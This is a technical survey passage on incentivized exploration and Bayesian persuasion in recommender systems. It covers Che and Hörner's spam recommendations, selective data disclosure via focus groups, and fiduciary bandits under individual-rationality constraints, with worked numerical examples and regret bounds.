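If a share α of arriving consumers try a good product, conclusive good news reaches the planner at rate λ(ρ + α), so news comes faster when more consumers try it. Here ρ is background learning, which happens whatever consumers do and may come from the planner's own research or from fans who would try any product. A bad product never generates good news, so the planner's belief p that the product is good falls for as long as no news arrives.

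Once good news has come, the planner recommends the product to everyone. The planner only has to decide what share of consumers to recommend it to when no news has come. Che and Hörner call recommendations made without news "spam". Each consumer sees only their own recommendation and can't tell whether it is spam or based on good news.

### How many consumers the planner can send without news

Let g be the probability that good news has come by now. The planner's belief is 1 if it has and p if it has not, and the two must average to the prior:

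g + (1 − g)p = p₀, so g = (p₀ − p)/(1 − p).

A consumer who follows a recommendation gains 1 − c if there was news and loses c − p on average if there was none. Following is worthwhile as long as

g(1 − c) ≥ (1 − g) · α · (c − p).

Substituting for g gives the largest share the planner can send without news:

α = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p)).

With p₀ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, this share α is about 0.14 when p has fallen to 0.25, 0.24 when p is 0.20, and 0.36 when p is 0.10. At p = 0.20, the chance that news has come is 0.125, so the expected gain is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The expected loss is 0.875 × 0.3 × α, which equals the gain when α is about 0.24.

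The planner can send more people as the product looks worse, because p falls only as learning goes on, and more learning makes it more likely that a recommendation rests on real news.

When the product is released, no one has learned anything about it yet. A consumer who gets a recommendation at that moment knows it can't be based on news, so the share starts at zero. It rises only if some information arrives without consumers' help. If ρ is zero, g stays at zero and nobody ever tries the product. In the earlier models, a disappointing result from the default could give the planner its first credible reason to recommend something else. Here the value of the alternative is already known, so that first reason has to come from background learning.

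### Three time paths

Suppose λ is 1 per month, so news about a good product would take a month on average to arrive if everyone tried it and there were no background learning. Let ρ be 0.1, and let the planner discount the future at 2.5 per cent a month.

Under full disclosure, nobody tries the product until background learning produces good news, which takes ten months on average if the product is good. A planner who could order consumers to try it would have everyone do so at once and would stop after 1.2 months without news. Under the optimal policy, as long as there is no news, the share of consumers who try the product is 9 per cent after one month, 14 per cent after 1.5 months, 24 per cent after 2.5 months and 36 per cent after 4.5 months, after which it drops to zero.

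The chance that the planner has discovered a good product develops as follows.

| | Month 1 | Month 2.5 | Month 4.5 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 10% | 22% | 36% | 70% |
| Optimal policy | 13% | 42% | 74% | 88% |
| Command | 67% | 77% | 81% | 91% |

The optimal policy closes about 60 per cent of the gap in discounted consumer surplus between full disclosure and command. But it leaves early consumers worse off than they would be under full disclosure, when some of them would benefit from background learning. Until month 4.5 their average surplus is exactly zero, the same as if the planner had said nothing.

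The slow start lowers welfare, but its length depends only weakly on the amount of background learning, because each trial makes later recommendations more credible. If ρ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the share would reach 14 per cent after 4.3 months instead of 1.5.

Under the threshold policies for fixed rewards, the average loss per agent vanishes as the line of agents grows. Che and Hörner point out that with a new product the loss does not vanish, because incentives delay learning in real time.

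### When exploration stops

The planner stops sending consumers without news when its belief falls to

p* = c(ρ + r/λ) / (1 − c + ρ + r/λ),

where r is the discount rate. In the example, p* is 0.10. At that point a trial loses 0.4 on average. It has a 0.10 chance of being a trial of a good product, and good news is worth 20, which is a surplus of 0.5 a month for ever, discounted at 2.5 per cent. But background learning would probably deliver the news eventually, and having it now rather than later is worth only a fifth of that 20. The benefit is therefore 0.10 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.4, which just covers the loss.

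A planner who could order agents to try the product would stop at the same belief as one who can only inform them, because for both the alternative to another trial is to wait for background learning. The optimal information policy takes longer to reach that belief. It also uses fewer trials, because more background learning happens in the meantime.

If p₀ is at least c, the planner can do as well as if it could command consumers. It recommends the product to everyone until its belief reaches p*. Until then, the recommendation carries no information, so consumers rely on the prior, which favours trying the product. Full disclosure would do worse, because consumers would stop as soon as p fell below c.

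If bad news about a product arrives faster than good news, the planner's belief that the product is good rises as long as no news arrives. When the prior is low enough, the planner sends nobody to try the product at first and starts once its belief passes a threshold. It starts later than a planner who could command consumers would, because it can send only a limited number of them, which makes starting less valuable.

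### Public ratings and the planner's own research

Star ratings and critics' scores are visible to everyone, so the planner cannot use them to send only some consumers to the product. If it has no news, it also cannot start recommending the product on a date known in advance. The chance that news arrives exactly then is negligible, so everyone would know that the recommendation was not based on news.

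When recommendations are public, the best policy is to start the campaign at a random time. In the example, if no news comes, the planner has about a 21 per cent chance of having started by month 4.5 and about a 64 per cent chance of never starting. Once consumers have accepted the first recommendation, later consumers have no reason to think differently, so the planner can keep recommending until its belief reaches p*. Learning is slower on average than with private recommendations, and welfare is lower.

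This result depends on consumers seeing past ratings. If they saw only the current rating, the planner could reproduce the private policy by dividing each hour into short slots and recommending the product in a few of them at random. Che and Hörner note that Amazon shows all its reviews and Yelp shows how a restaurant's ratings have changed from month to month.

The planner can also study the product. Che and Hörner's example is the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. Such research substitutes for consumers' trials and makes recommendations credible. When the planner chooses how much to spend on research, spending peaks on the day of release in their numerical solution. In the first days, the planner does more research than it would under full disclosure, even though no consumer would ever explore then.

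Consumers who believe every recommendation can play a similar role. If there is no background learning but a tenth of consumers are this trusting, the planner in the example should recommend the product to everyone for the first 1.6 months. Sceptical consumers ignore these recommendations, but the trusting minority's experiences gradually make the planner credible. The planner then recommends the product to a limited share of consumers, small enough that sceptics follow the recommendations too. This resembles the launch campaigns of new shows, though the trusting consumers bear the losses from the early trials.

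### Consumers who differ, or who can wait

So far, all consumers have had the same cost. If there are two cost levels and the planner knows each consumer's, perhaps from viewing history, it can have a larger share of the low-cost group try the product. It stops trials by the high-cost group before those by the low-cost group, but later than it would if it could order consumers to try the product, because trials by the high-cost group make recommendations to the low-cost group more credible.

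The optimal policy changes when costs are private. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, shows that full disclosure is then optimal if costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

A consumer who believes the product is good with probability q will try it if their cost is below q, so a fraction q of consumers try it. Consumers' beliefs must average to the prior, so the fraction who try it, averaged over news and no news, is 0.3 whatever the planner says. Suppose p is 0.20. Under full disclosure, everyone tries the product if there has been news, and 20 per cent do if there has not. If the planner says nothing, 30 per cent try it in both cases. Silence therefore adds ten explorers per hundred consumers when there is no news, but loses 70 satisfied customers per hundred when the planner knows the product is good. Full disclosure is also less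 damaging here than with a single cost, because people with low costs explore anyway.

Consumers who can wait create another problem. In the example, a consumer who arrives just before month 4.5 expects a surplus of zero, while one who arrives just after expects 0.11. Anyone who could wait would, and the early exploration would collapse.

The 2015 version solves for the best policy in this case. The planner says nothing for a while after release, even if good news arrives, so early consumers wait. It then sends a burst of recommendations to everyone who has been waiting, and tapers them off gradually so that nobody gains by delaying further. Explorers must now expect a positive surplus, so the planner can get less exploration from them at any given belief. With enough background learning, exploration is no longer worthwhile and full disclosure is best.

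### Two providers with mixed reviews

Che and Hörner's model is simple because its news is conclusive, but few real reviews are conclusive. *Crowdsourcing Exploration* (Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva, 2018) studies a platform with two service providers, each of which succeeds with an unknown fixed probability. One consumer arrives per period, and the planner maximizes total discounted consumer surplus over an infinite horizon. If the planner could assign consumers to providers, it would always choose the provider with the higher Gittins index, which is the highest average discounted reward obtainable by trying a provider and stopping at the best time. The index exceeds the provider's expected reward when there is still something useful to learn.

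They begin with a new product and a rival of known quality. The planner can then do as well as it could by command, unless the new product looks no better than the rival at the outset but the planner would still like it tried. In that case nobody ever tries it, whatever the planner says. This agrees with Che and Hörner's results for ρ = 0, where the planner does as well as by command if p₀ is at least c and cannot get anyone to try the product if p₀ is lower.

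In their example, the rival succeeds 27 per cent of the time, any success rate is equally likely for the newcomer, and the discount factor is 0.9 per period. Under full disclosure, agents abandon the newcomer if its first two trials fail, because its expected success rate falls to 25 per cent. The planner would keep trying it even after three failures, because its index is 0.30, still above the rival's 0.27, although its expected success rate is only 20 per cent.

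The planner can get the fourth consumer to try the newcomer by hiding only whether it has had one success or none. If the newcomer has had two or three successes, the planner can report the exact record. Otherwise it gives the same message in both cases. One success and no successes are equally likely, so a consumer who hears that message expects a success rate of 30 per cent and tries the newcomer.

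In this simple case the planner doesn't need commitment, because it recommends the provider it wants the consumer to choose, and on average that is good advice. Che and Hörner's planner needs commitment more when p₀ is below c, since it would always like to send more consumers to the product than it has promised.

When both providers are uncertain, the planner usually does worse than it would if it could choose for consumers. Suppose the first provider has a record equivalent to ten successes and two failures, the second has a record equivalent to two successes and two failures, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the first provider then failed four times in a row, the planner would want to try the second. But the fifth consumer knows that even after four failures the first provider's expected success rate would be 62.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for the second, so no message can persuade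 that consumer to switch.

The optimal policy solves a linear program, but with 20 periods there are already about a trillion possible records. Papanastasiou and his co-authors therefore test a simpler rule, which for 50 periods favours the provider with the higher index as far as incentives allow, and then discloses everything. They define the gain from learning as the difference between commanding consumers and giving them no information. In 12 simulated cases the rule captured 84 to 100 per cent of this gain, and full disclosure captured 6 to 88 per cent. Full disclosure did worst when consumers knew the better-looking provider well and the other hardly at all, which is the usual position of a newcomer. One pair of priors appears twice in the results, with 100 per cent in one row and 95 in the other, so differences of a few points mean little.

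Vague messages also reduce the subsidies a planner must pay. Suppose the new product has an expected success rate of 50 per cent and its rival a known rate of 53 per cent. Under full disclosure, getting the second consumer to try the new product requires no subsidy if the first trial succeeded and about 0.075 if it failed, or 0.038 on average. If the planner recommends the new product regardless of the first result, a subsidy of 0.03 is enough. Papanastasiou and colleagues put the saving at 25 per cent, but that figure comes from rounding, and the actual saving is about 20 per cent.

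## Showing agents selected past outcomes instead of a recommendation

Nearly every policy so far recommends an action without showing the agent any evidence for it. The agent must either take the policy on trust or check the advice, which requires knowing the planner's algorithm and working out what it would recommend after every possible history. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, doubt that real customers would do either. Their planner instead shows each agent a set of earlier agents' actions and rewards, like a page of reviews, and lets the agent choose. The planner still withholds information, but it must decide before anyone arrives who will see whose results.

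### Choosing the reviews before anyone writes them

The planner decides in advance, based only on places in line, which earlier agents' results each agent will see. This choice can't depend on how anyone fared, so the planner can't selectively hide bad results for an action it wants agents to try. Agents can infer nothing from a missing result, because it would be missing whether it was good or bad. By contrast, when a seller decides which facts to show after learning them, buyers suspect the worst about whatever is missing.

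The planner must also ensure that an agent who sees someone's result sees everything that person saw. Otherwise, if agent 3 saw only that agent 2 had tried the less popular of two actions, agent 3 might guess that agent 1 had reported a bad experience with the other one. When agent 3 sees agent 1's result too, agent 3 can learn nothing more from agent 2's choice.

Agents can therefore take the reviews at face value. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent draws the same conclusions from the data as it would if someone had fixed in advance which actions to try. The agent doesn't need to know how the planner organizes the rest of the line.

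### How agents read the data

Each trial is a success or a failure, and each action's success rate lies between one third and two thirds. Every agent estimates the success rate of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The model restricts these estimates in only two ways:

- If the agent sees n trials of an action, and n is at least some constant N, the estimate is within 1/(16√n) of the average reward.
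- If the agent sees no trials of an action, the estimate is at least 1/3.

If an agent sees at least one trial but fewer than N, its estimate can be anything. N is therefore the number of trials an agent must see to overcome its initial opinions.

This approach requires much weaker assumptions about agents than the Bayesian model does. Agents don't need to share a prior or reason about what other agents saw, and the planner doesn't need to know what they believe. One agent may be optimistic about Chinese restaurants, and another may choose partly at random. Bayesian agents with independent Beta priors also fit the model if N is large enough.

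Agents' estimates may differ only slightly from the average, though. An agent who sees 100 reviews averaging 0.6 must estimate a value between 0.594 and 0.606, while chance alone typically moves such an average by about 0.05. This limit corresponds to η = 1/256, where η is Banihashem and colleagues' measure of how far agents may stray from the average. The planner relies on small random differences between data sets to change what agents do, and larger personal biases could outweigh those differences.

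### Many small groups instead of one long chain

Suppose the default succeeds 60 per cent of the time and action 2 succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Agents choose the action with the higher average reward, treat an untried action as having an average of 1/2, and take the default if the averages are equal.

Under full disclosure, all agents form one long chain. The first takes the default, and nobody tries action 2 until the default has failed more often than it has succeeded. With probability 1/3 that never happens. If it does and the first trial of action 2 fails, action 2's average is 0 and nobody takes it again. So in 57 per cent of cases the better action gets at most one trial, however many agents there are.

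The planner could instead split the first 2,000 agents into 1,000 pairs. In each pair, the first agent sees nothing and takes the default, and the second sees only the first agent's result. If the first trial fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time, the second agent tries action 2. A single pair is less likely to try action 2 than the long chain, which does so 67 per cent of the time. But the pairs are independent, so with ten pairs the probability that none of them tries action 2 is 0.6 per cent. With 1,000 pairs, about 400 try it.

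Everyone after the first 2,000 agents sees the pooled results of the pairs, roughly 1,600 trials of the default and 400 of action 2. Action 2 has the higher average in these results about 97 per cent of the time. The pairs lose 80 units of expected reward compared with always taking action 2. The long chain loses at least 0.028 per agent on average, so its total loss exceeds that of the pairs by about the 3,000th agent.

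Immorlica and colleagues call such groups focus groups. With more stubborn agents, the groups have to be longer so that a run of failures can overcome the agents' initial opinions. For K actions, (K − 1)N + 1 agents are enough to ensure that the group tries every action if every trial fails. After N failures, the agents' estimate for an action is below the 1/3 they still assign to any untried action, so they choose no action more than N times while another is untried.

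The agents in a group have to see one another's results. If 20 agents took the default before any reviews appeared, the next one would see an average below 1/2 only 13 per cent of the time, instead of 40 per cent, and after 100 such agents, less than 2 per cent of the time. The groups also have to stay separate. If everybody can see the results of a few early celebrities who settled on the worse action, everyone else may follow them.

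In this two-level policy, the focus groups explore and everyone else exploits. With T₁ groups, the first level adds about T₁ to regret. Later agents are likely to confuse the two actions only if the success rates differ by less than about 1/√T₁. Total regret is therefore about T₁ + T/√T₁, which is smallest when T₁ is about T^(2/3). Regret is then also about T^(2/3), the best rate for a planner who fixes the amount of exploration in advance.

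### A middle level that explores only when needed

A better rate requires more exploration when the actions are close and less when one is clearly worse. The planner can't add focus groups after seeing results, because it has already fixed who sees what. Immorlica and colleagues get around this by adding a middle level. The planner divides the focus groups into clusters and gives each cluster its own team of agents, who see all of that cluster's results and nothing else. Agents in the third level see everything.

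Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 of the pairs above. If action 2 succeeds only 45 per cent of the time, it looks worse than the default in practically every cluster, so every team takes the default and exploration stops by itself. If action 2 succeeds 61 per cent of the time, a single cluster has too little data to reliably show such a small difference, and the default looks better in about 36 per cent of clusters. With ten clusters, there is a 99 per cent chance that some teams take the default while others take action 2. If the teams are large, the third level gets many trials of both actions. Each team member takes the action that looks better on the data it has, without exploring on purpose.

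The second level can be much larger than the first because its agents make smaller mistakes. If the first level has about R agents, it loses at most about R in total. Its outcomes reveal any difference between actions larger than about 1/√R, so each second-level agent loses at most about 1/√R, and the level can have R√R agents before its total loss exceeds R. By the same reasoning, the third level can have R times the square root of the second level's size. With a million agents, R is about 2,700 and the second level has about 139,000 agents. In general, regret with three levels is about T^(4/7) for T agents.

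Each extra level lowers the exponent further. With L levels, regret is about T^γ, where

γ = 2^(L−1) / (2^L − 1).

The figures for a million agents, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Levels | Regret | Regret for a million agents | Agents below the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 | 142,000 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 | 463,000 |
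| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 | 948,000 |

A planner who gives orders has regret of about √T, or 1,000 here, and about log log T levels are enough to match that rate. But more levels leave more of the line choosing on partial data, as the last column shows. The planner can avoid this by running the scheme on a small fraction of the line and showing everyone after that the full history, which raises regret only by logarithmic factors.

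No algorithm with the same number of stages could do much better, even if agents obeyed orders. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) studies learning with two actions when the learner can change course only a few times, as in medical trials that treat patients in waves. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to any number of actions and shows that, with M stages, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least about T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the algorithm chooses the length of each stage as it goes. When M = L, the exponent equals γ.

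### Overlapping layers

Repeating the middle level is not enough to add a fourth or fifth. Teams at each level need different data so that chance can favour different actions in different teams. If no two teams shared data, each team would need its own σ teams in the level below, and the number of clusters at the bottom would grow by a factor of σ with every extra level.

Immorlica and colleagues avoid this by letting teams reuse data. Each level has σ² teams, arranged in a grid of σ rows and σ columns. A team in column v sees the results of every team in row v of the level below, along with everything those teams saw. All the teams in a column therefore have the same data, and if action 2 happens to look better in those data, the whole column takes it. Each row contains one team from every column, so if each action happens to look better in at least one column, every team in the next level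 up sees plenty of trials of both actions.

Teams in different columns share data from lower levels. This does little harm, because each level is much larger than all the levels below it combined, so the newest results dominate the averages.

Some differences between actions may be too large for chance to hide reliably but too small for every team to notice. The planner therefore pairs each team with a larger one that sees the same data, and shows the larger team's results only to agents two or more levels up. By then there are enough trials to identify the better action.

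With more levels and different team sizes, the same arrangement also has low regret when the two success rates are far apart. If they differ by Δ, regret is at most the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate for every Δ. Under this arrangement, the number of past outcomes that agent t sees is at least t divided by a power of log T.

### What the planner gives up and what it gains

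The constants behind these rates are very large. The three-level theorem uses 1,024 × log T clusters, so that chance is almost certain to favour each action by a wide enough margin in at least one cluster. The first two levels then need a line of more than about 4 × 10²⁴ agents. Ten clusters were enough in the example, but the theorem doesn't cover so few.

The guarantee for focus groups is just as loose. The proof counts only the case in which every member of the group fails, and each failure may have a probability as low as 1/3. With two actions, the guaranteed probability that a group tries both is 1/9 if N is 1, and 1 in 177,147 if N is 10. Bayesian agents with a uniform prior on each action satisfy the model's assumption only if N is at least 252, which lowers the guarantee to about 10⁻¹²¹. Yet pairs of these agents would behave exactly like the pairs in the example, which try action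 2 with a probability of 40 per cent.

When agents see selected past outcomes, regret grows exponentially with the number of actions, because a group has to be unlucky with every other action before it tries the last one. With recommendations, regret grows only polynomially, at least when the priors are independent and well behaved.

In return, agents have to take far less on trust. Each one sees the complete history of the earlier agents who can affect its data, and the planner can publish the full plan of who sees whom without weakening anyone's incentives. The planner must still keep to that plan, because moving an agent to a different team after seeing the results would mean choosing the evidence that agent sees.

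A planner can keep a promise to show agents a fixed list of past reviews much more easily than a promise to run a particular algorithm. Immorlica and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly audit a bandit algorithm, because its code is often tied to other parts of a platform that change or are confidential. Even an honest planner may depart from the announced algorithm by mistake, because these programs are hard to debug.

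Agents in different groups will see different averages for the same restaurant, and they may compare them. The averages differ less as the data sets grow, and the planner can put members of a family in the same group. The scheme also tolerates a little leakage between groups. New restaurants are harder to accommodate. The simplest solution is to restart the scheme each time one opens, which multiplies regret by about the square root of the number of restaurants.

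## A planner that may not send agents below the default

A BIC recommendation protects an agent only on average over everything the agent does not know. The planner knows more and may expect this agent to do worse than with the default. A planner who shows selected past outcomes at least leaves the choice to the agent, whereas a recommendation policy relies on agents following advice that the planner would not take in their place.

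The threshold policy for two fixed rewards can send an agent to an action that the planner expects to be worse than the default. In the earlier example, the default gives a reward anywhere from 0 to 1, and action 2 gives 1 with probability 0.4. If the default gave agents 1 and 2 a reward of 0.95, the planner tells agent 3 to try action 2, even though it knows the default would give the same reward again and expects action 2 to give only 0.4. The policy sends agent 3 on such a trial one time in five, and the expected loss in those cases averages 0.5.

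Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that users would naturally see such advice as a betrayal of trust.

The usual reply is that nobody has deceived agent 3. The agent knows the policy, including that "try action 2" may mean a blind trial, and it still averages 0.592 by following the recommendation, compared with 0.5 without a planner. Anyone choosing in advance between this policy and no planner would choose the policy.

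The reply is strongest where agents see the policy. Li and Slivkins (2022) study such a setting in *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, since investigators fix a trial's design in advance and disclose it to patients for informed consent. Few users of a navigation app know how it chooses which routes to recommend.

The reply also compares the policy only with having no planner. Agents 2 and 3 would both do better if the planner shared everything it knew, and people usually judge an adviser by what the adviser knew. The paper's title comes from the legal term "fiduciary", which means someone with a duty to act in a client's interest.

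### Before the draw and after it

Bahar and colleagues keep the fixed-reward model, with K actions whose independent rewards are whole numbers from 0 to H. The planner may choose its recommendation by lottery, drawing each action a with probability p(a). The benchmark is the default's reward, R₁, which the planner knows once agent 1 has taken it. Economists use the term "individual rationality" for a guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, and this model has a weaker and a stronger version of it.

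The weaker constraint, ex-ante individual rationality, applies before the draw. Given everything the planner knows, the lottery as a whole must be worth at least the default:

Σ p(a) · E[ Rₐ | planner's data ] ≥ E[ R₁ | planner's data ].

The stronger constraint, ex-post individual rationality, applies after the draw. Every action that the planner might draw must satisfy the inequality by itself:

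E[ Rₐ | planner's data ] ≥ E[ R₁ | planner's data ] whenever p(a) > 0.

The expected reward of an action is the reward it gave if somebody has tried it, and the prior mean if nobody has.

Even the stronger constraint leaves the planner some room to explore. If the default yielded a reward of 8 and another action has already yielded 20, the planner may still send someone to an untested action with a prior mean of 10, although an agent who saw all the data would choose the action that yielded 20.

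With only two actions, the planner can do no better than full disclosure under either constraint. A lottery between a default known to yield R₁ and an action with a lower mean has an expected reward below R₁, so the planner can test action 2 only when an informed agent would try it anyway. In the example above, agents from the fourth on get an average reward of 0.628 instead of 0.700. The weaker constraint allows more exploration only when there are at least three actions.

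### One mixture with numbers

In *Fiduciary Bandits*, a talk on the paper, Ben-Porat (2020) uses an example with four actions. The default's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 40. The ranges for actions 2, 3 and 4 are 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, so the four prior means are 20, 15, 10 and 5.

If the default pays 17, no untested action and no mixture of them is worth as much, so exploration ends after agent 1 under either constraint. If it pays 12, the planner may recommend action 2, with its mean of 15, but action 3 falls short. The stronger constraint therefore rules action 3 out. Under the weaker one, the planner can draw action 3 with probability q as long as

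15(1 − q) + 10q ≥ 12,

which allows q up to 0.6. At that limit the lottery is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 to agent 2, exactly what the default would pay.

The surplus that action 2 offers over the default offsets the risk of action 3, but the planner can use it only once. If the planner simply recommended action 2, there would be a 13/31 (42 per cent) chance that action 2 yielded 12 or less, leaving nothing to mix with action 3. With the lottery, this happens only if the planner draws action 2 and it yields 12 or less, which has a probability of 17 per cent. If the planner draws action 3 and it turns out badly, it can still recommend action 2 to the next agent.

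If action 2 succeeds with a reward of 16, the planner can easily get action 3 tested. It runs a lottery between the two actions that selects action 3 with probability (16 − 12)/(16 − 10) = 2/3, and repeats it with each new agent until one draws action 3, which takes 1.5 agents on average.

The weaker, ex-ante constraint only partly answers the original objection. An agent who draws action 3 in the first lottery still takes an action that the planner expects to be 2 worse than the default. But that agent also had a 40 per cent chance of drawing an action that the planner expected to be 3 better, and the planner did not know how the draw would fall. Under BIC, the planner can offset an agent's expected loss with gains in situations it already knows have not occurred, whereas the ex-ante constraint lets it offset the loss only with other outcomes of a lottery it actually runs.

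### The algorithm

Bahar and colleagues' algorithm, Fiduciary Explore & Exploit, at first assumes that agents do as the planner says:

1. Agent 1 takes the default, which reveals R₁.
2. Each following agent gets a lottery over untested actions that is worth at least R₁. This phase ends when some action pays more than R₁, or when no permitted lottery remains.
3. If an action has beaten the default, the planner mixes the best one found with each untested action in turn, until agents have tried every action that could still be better. Otherwise it skips this step.
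4. Everyone else gets the best action found.

The hard part is choosing the lotteries in step 2. There are infinitely many, but the planner needs to consider only permitted lotteries over one or two actions. Any permitted lottery is an average of these, and the best of them does at least as well as the average. The planner can then work backwards from the last untested action and compute the whole plan before anyone arrives.

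The paper follows one run through the four-action example, where the true rewards are 6, 3, 7 and 2. Agent 1 takes the default and gets 6. Agent 2 gets action 2 with probability 0.1 and action 4 with probability 0.9, for an expected reward of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. The draw gives action 2, which has a reward of 3. Agent 3 gets action 3 with probability 0.2 and action 4 with probability 0.8, again for an expected reward of 6. The draw gives action 3, whose reward of 7 beats the default. The planner then mixes actions 3 and 4 with equal probability, because 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. Once an agent draws action 4 and gets 2, every later agent gets action 3.

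To prove that the algorithm is asymptotically optimal, Bahar and colleagues compare it with a policy that has access to an oracle. As soon as that policy finds any action better than the default, the oracle reveals which action is best. Even then, the policy's average reward cannot exceed the value of the best plan for step 2. The algorithm reaches the same value without an oracle, after a delay. Step 2 takes at most K agents. In step 3, each lottery draws the untested action with probability at least 1/H, because the best action found exceeds the default by at least 1 and the untested action's mean by at most H. Exploration therefore takes at most K + KH agents on average, and each loses at most H.

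In the example that is at most 164 agents and 6,560 units of reward in total, or less than 0.01 per agent in a line of a million. The paper's formal definition of asymptotic optimality requires the loss per agent to shrink faster than one over the number of agents. This bound shrinks only in proportion to one over that number, so the proof shows only that the total loss stays bounded however long the line is.

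Computing the plan takes on the order of 2^K · K² · H² steps, which is about 670 billion for K = 20 actions and rewards up to H = 40. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a rule that only has to sort the actions. The planner must be able to rank the actions that look worse than the default so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward. The rule then pairs any untested action that looks better than the default with the highest-ranked one that looks worse.

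Suppose the default always gives a reward of 0 and the other four actions have normally distributed rewards with equal variance and means of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The planner can start by drawing the action with mean 2 with probability 1/3 and the action with mean −1 with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of exactly 0. The proof relies on the fact that, as long as no observed reward beats the default, the probability that the planner gets to test all the actions does not depend on which pairs it uses. In this example, that probability is exactly one half. Without the ranking, the rule can fail, and the 2025 paper contains only a conjecture about its replacement.

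### Agents who can refuse

Individual rationality does not imply incentive compatibility. For example, an agent who knows it is second in line and is told to take action 4 would rather take the default or action 2. Bahar and colleagues solve this with hidden exploration, as Mansour and colleagues do for noisy rewards. They divide the line into phases of B agents. In each phase, one agent chosen at random gets a recommendation from the algorithm. The planner recommends the default to the others until it has found a better action, and after that it recommends the action that looks best.

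The planner has to withhold some good advice. When the default has yielded 12, action 2 is the best choice in expectation for every agent, but the planner keeps recommending the default to the agents who are not exploring. If they all took action 2, the planner could lose its only means of testing action 3.

Agents follow this policy if, for each action, there is some chance that all the other actions' rewards turn out to be lower than its prior mean. If each action's prior mean exceeds all the other rewards by more than ξ with probability above γ, a phase of about H/(ξγ) agents is long enough. In the four-action example, that is about 8,300 agents per phase, because the planner relies on rare cases in which even action 4 looks best. If agents know nothing about their place in line, the algorithm works without phases once the line is long enough. For this example, the theorem guarantees that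 with about 1.4 billion agents.

### What the constraints cost

The table gives the average reward per agent in the four-action example once exploration is over.

| | When the default pays 12 | Over all default rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 12.00 | 20.00 |
| Full disclosure | 17.52 | 23.92 |
| Stronger constraint | 17.52 | 23.99 |
| Weaker constraint | 18.08 | 24.04 |
| Command | 18.36 | 24.54 |

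The weaker constraint recovers most of the loss when the default's payoff is 12, but little of the loss overall. More than 90% of the remaining loss comes from cases in which the default's payoff is above 15. No lottery over untested actions has an expected payoff that high, so the planner has to stop exploring, even though action 2 can yield up to 30.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose the default always pays 1, and each of ten other actions pays 10 with a probability just under 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Neither constraint allows any of the ten to be tried even once, so every agent gets 1, while a planner who gives orders would reach an average of about 6.9. With many such actions and a top reward of H, the ratio of the second payoff to the first approaches H.

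The gap between the two constraints can also grow in proportion to H. Suppose the default pays 10 with probability just over 1/9 and 1 otherwise, another action always pays 2, and the ten risky actions are the same as before. When the default pays 1, the weaker constraint lets the planner mix the sure 2 with a risky action and choose the risky one almost every time. The stronger constraint forbids this, because each risky action's mean is just below 1. The long-run average is 7.5 under the weaker constraint and 2.9 under the stronger one. Bahar and colleagues say the ratio can reach (H + 2)/3, which would be 4 here if there were many risky actions. Their proof leaves out the probability that the default pays 1, and the correct limit is about 3.5.

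These extreme cases exaggerate how much individual rationality limits a planner whose agents can refuse. The comparison assumes obedient agents, but in both cases no BIC policy could get agents to try a risky action even without the individual rationality constraint, because they always have a sure alternative that looks better.

The four-action example is a fairer test, since hidden exploration without the constraint would eventually get every action tried and reach 24.54. There the weaker constraint lowers reward by about 0.5 per agent, or half a million units in a line of a million agents. It prevents at most one blind trial of each of three actions, and their combined expected loss compared with the default could never exceed 90 units.

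## Agents who know things the planner does not

Hidden exploration works because an agent cannot tell whether the planner recommends an action to test it or because it looks best. The planner can be sure of this only if it knows everything the agent knows. In practice, a planner may not know what an agent likes, whom the agent has talked to, or what evidence the agent has gathered alone.

### Agents with different tastes

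*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives every agent a type, such as vegan or meat-eater. An agent's reward depends on its type, its action and a fixed state of the world that nobody knows at first. With public types, the planner knows an agent's type before recommending anything. With reported types, the agent states its type only after acting, for instance in a survey, when it has no reason to lie. With private types, the planner never learns an agent's type.

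The paper's main example can be told as a story about restaurants. Half of the diners in a town are vegans and half are meat-eaters. The town's two restaurants both suit one group better, but nobody knows which. Diners get these rewards:

| | Default | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group that the restaurants suit | 3 | 4 |
| Other group | 2 | 0 |

Diners who don't know which group the restaurants suit expect 2.5 from the default and 2 from action 2, so agent 1 takes the default. If types are public or reported, agent 1's meal reveals which group the restaurants suit. For example, if a vegan gets 3, they suit vegans. The planner can then send each group to its better restaurant, for an average reward of 3. If types are private, the planner sees a reward of 3 half the time whichever group the restaurants suit, so it learns nothing from any number of meals. Everyone stays with the default and averages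 2.5.

When types are public, the planner can explore every combination of type and action that any BIC policy could reach. It works in phases, much like Mansour and colleagues' planner for groups of agents, with a separate sequence of recommendations for each type, and it pools the results after each phase. Regret stays bounded when measured against the best action that each type can be persuaded to take.

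A wider mix of public types can only help the planner. In the earlier example, no message could persuade drivers to take an interstate worth 0 on average, because the parkway was always worth between 1 and 3. Suppose a few drivers live beside the interstate and gain an extra 4 from using it. They take it unprompted, so the app learns its value that day and can send the other drivers there on the 30 per cent of days when it is better for them too. This works even if the app has no data on where drivers live, because only those residents would take the interstate unprompted.

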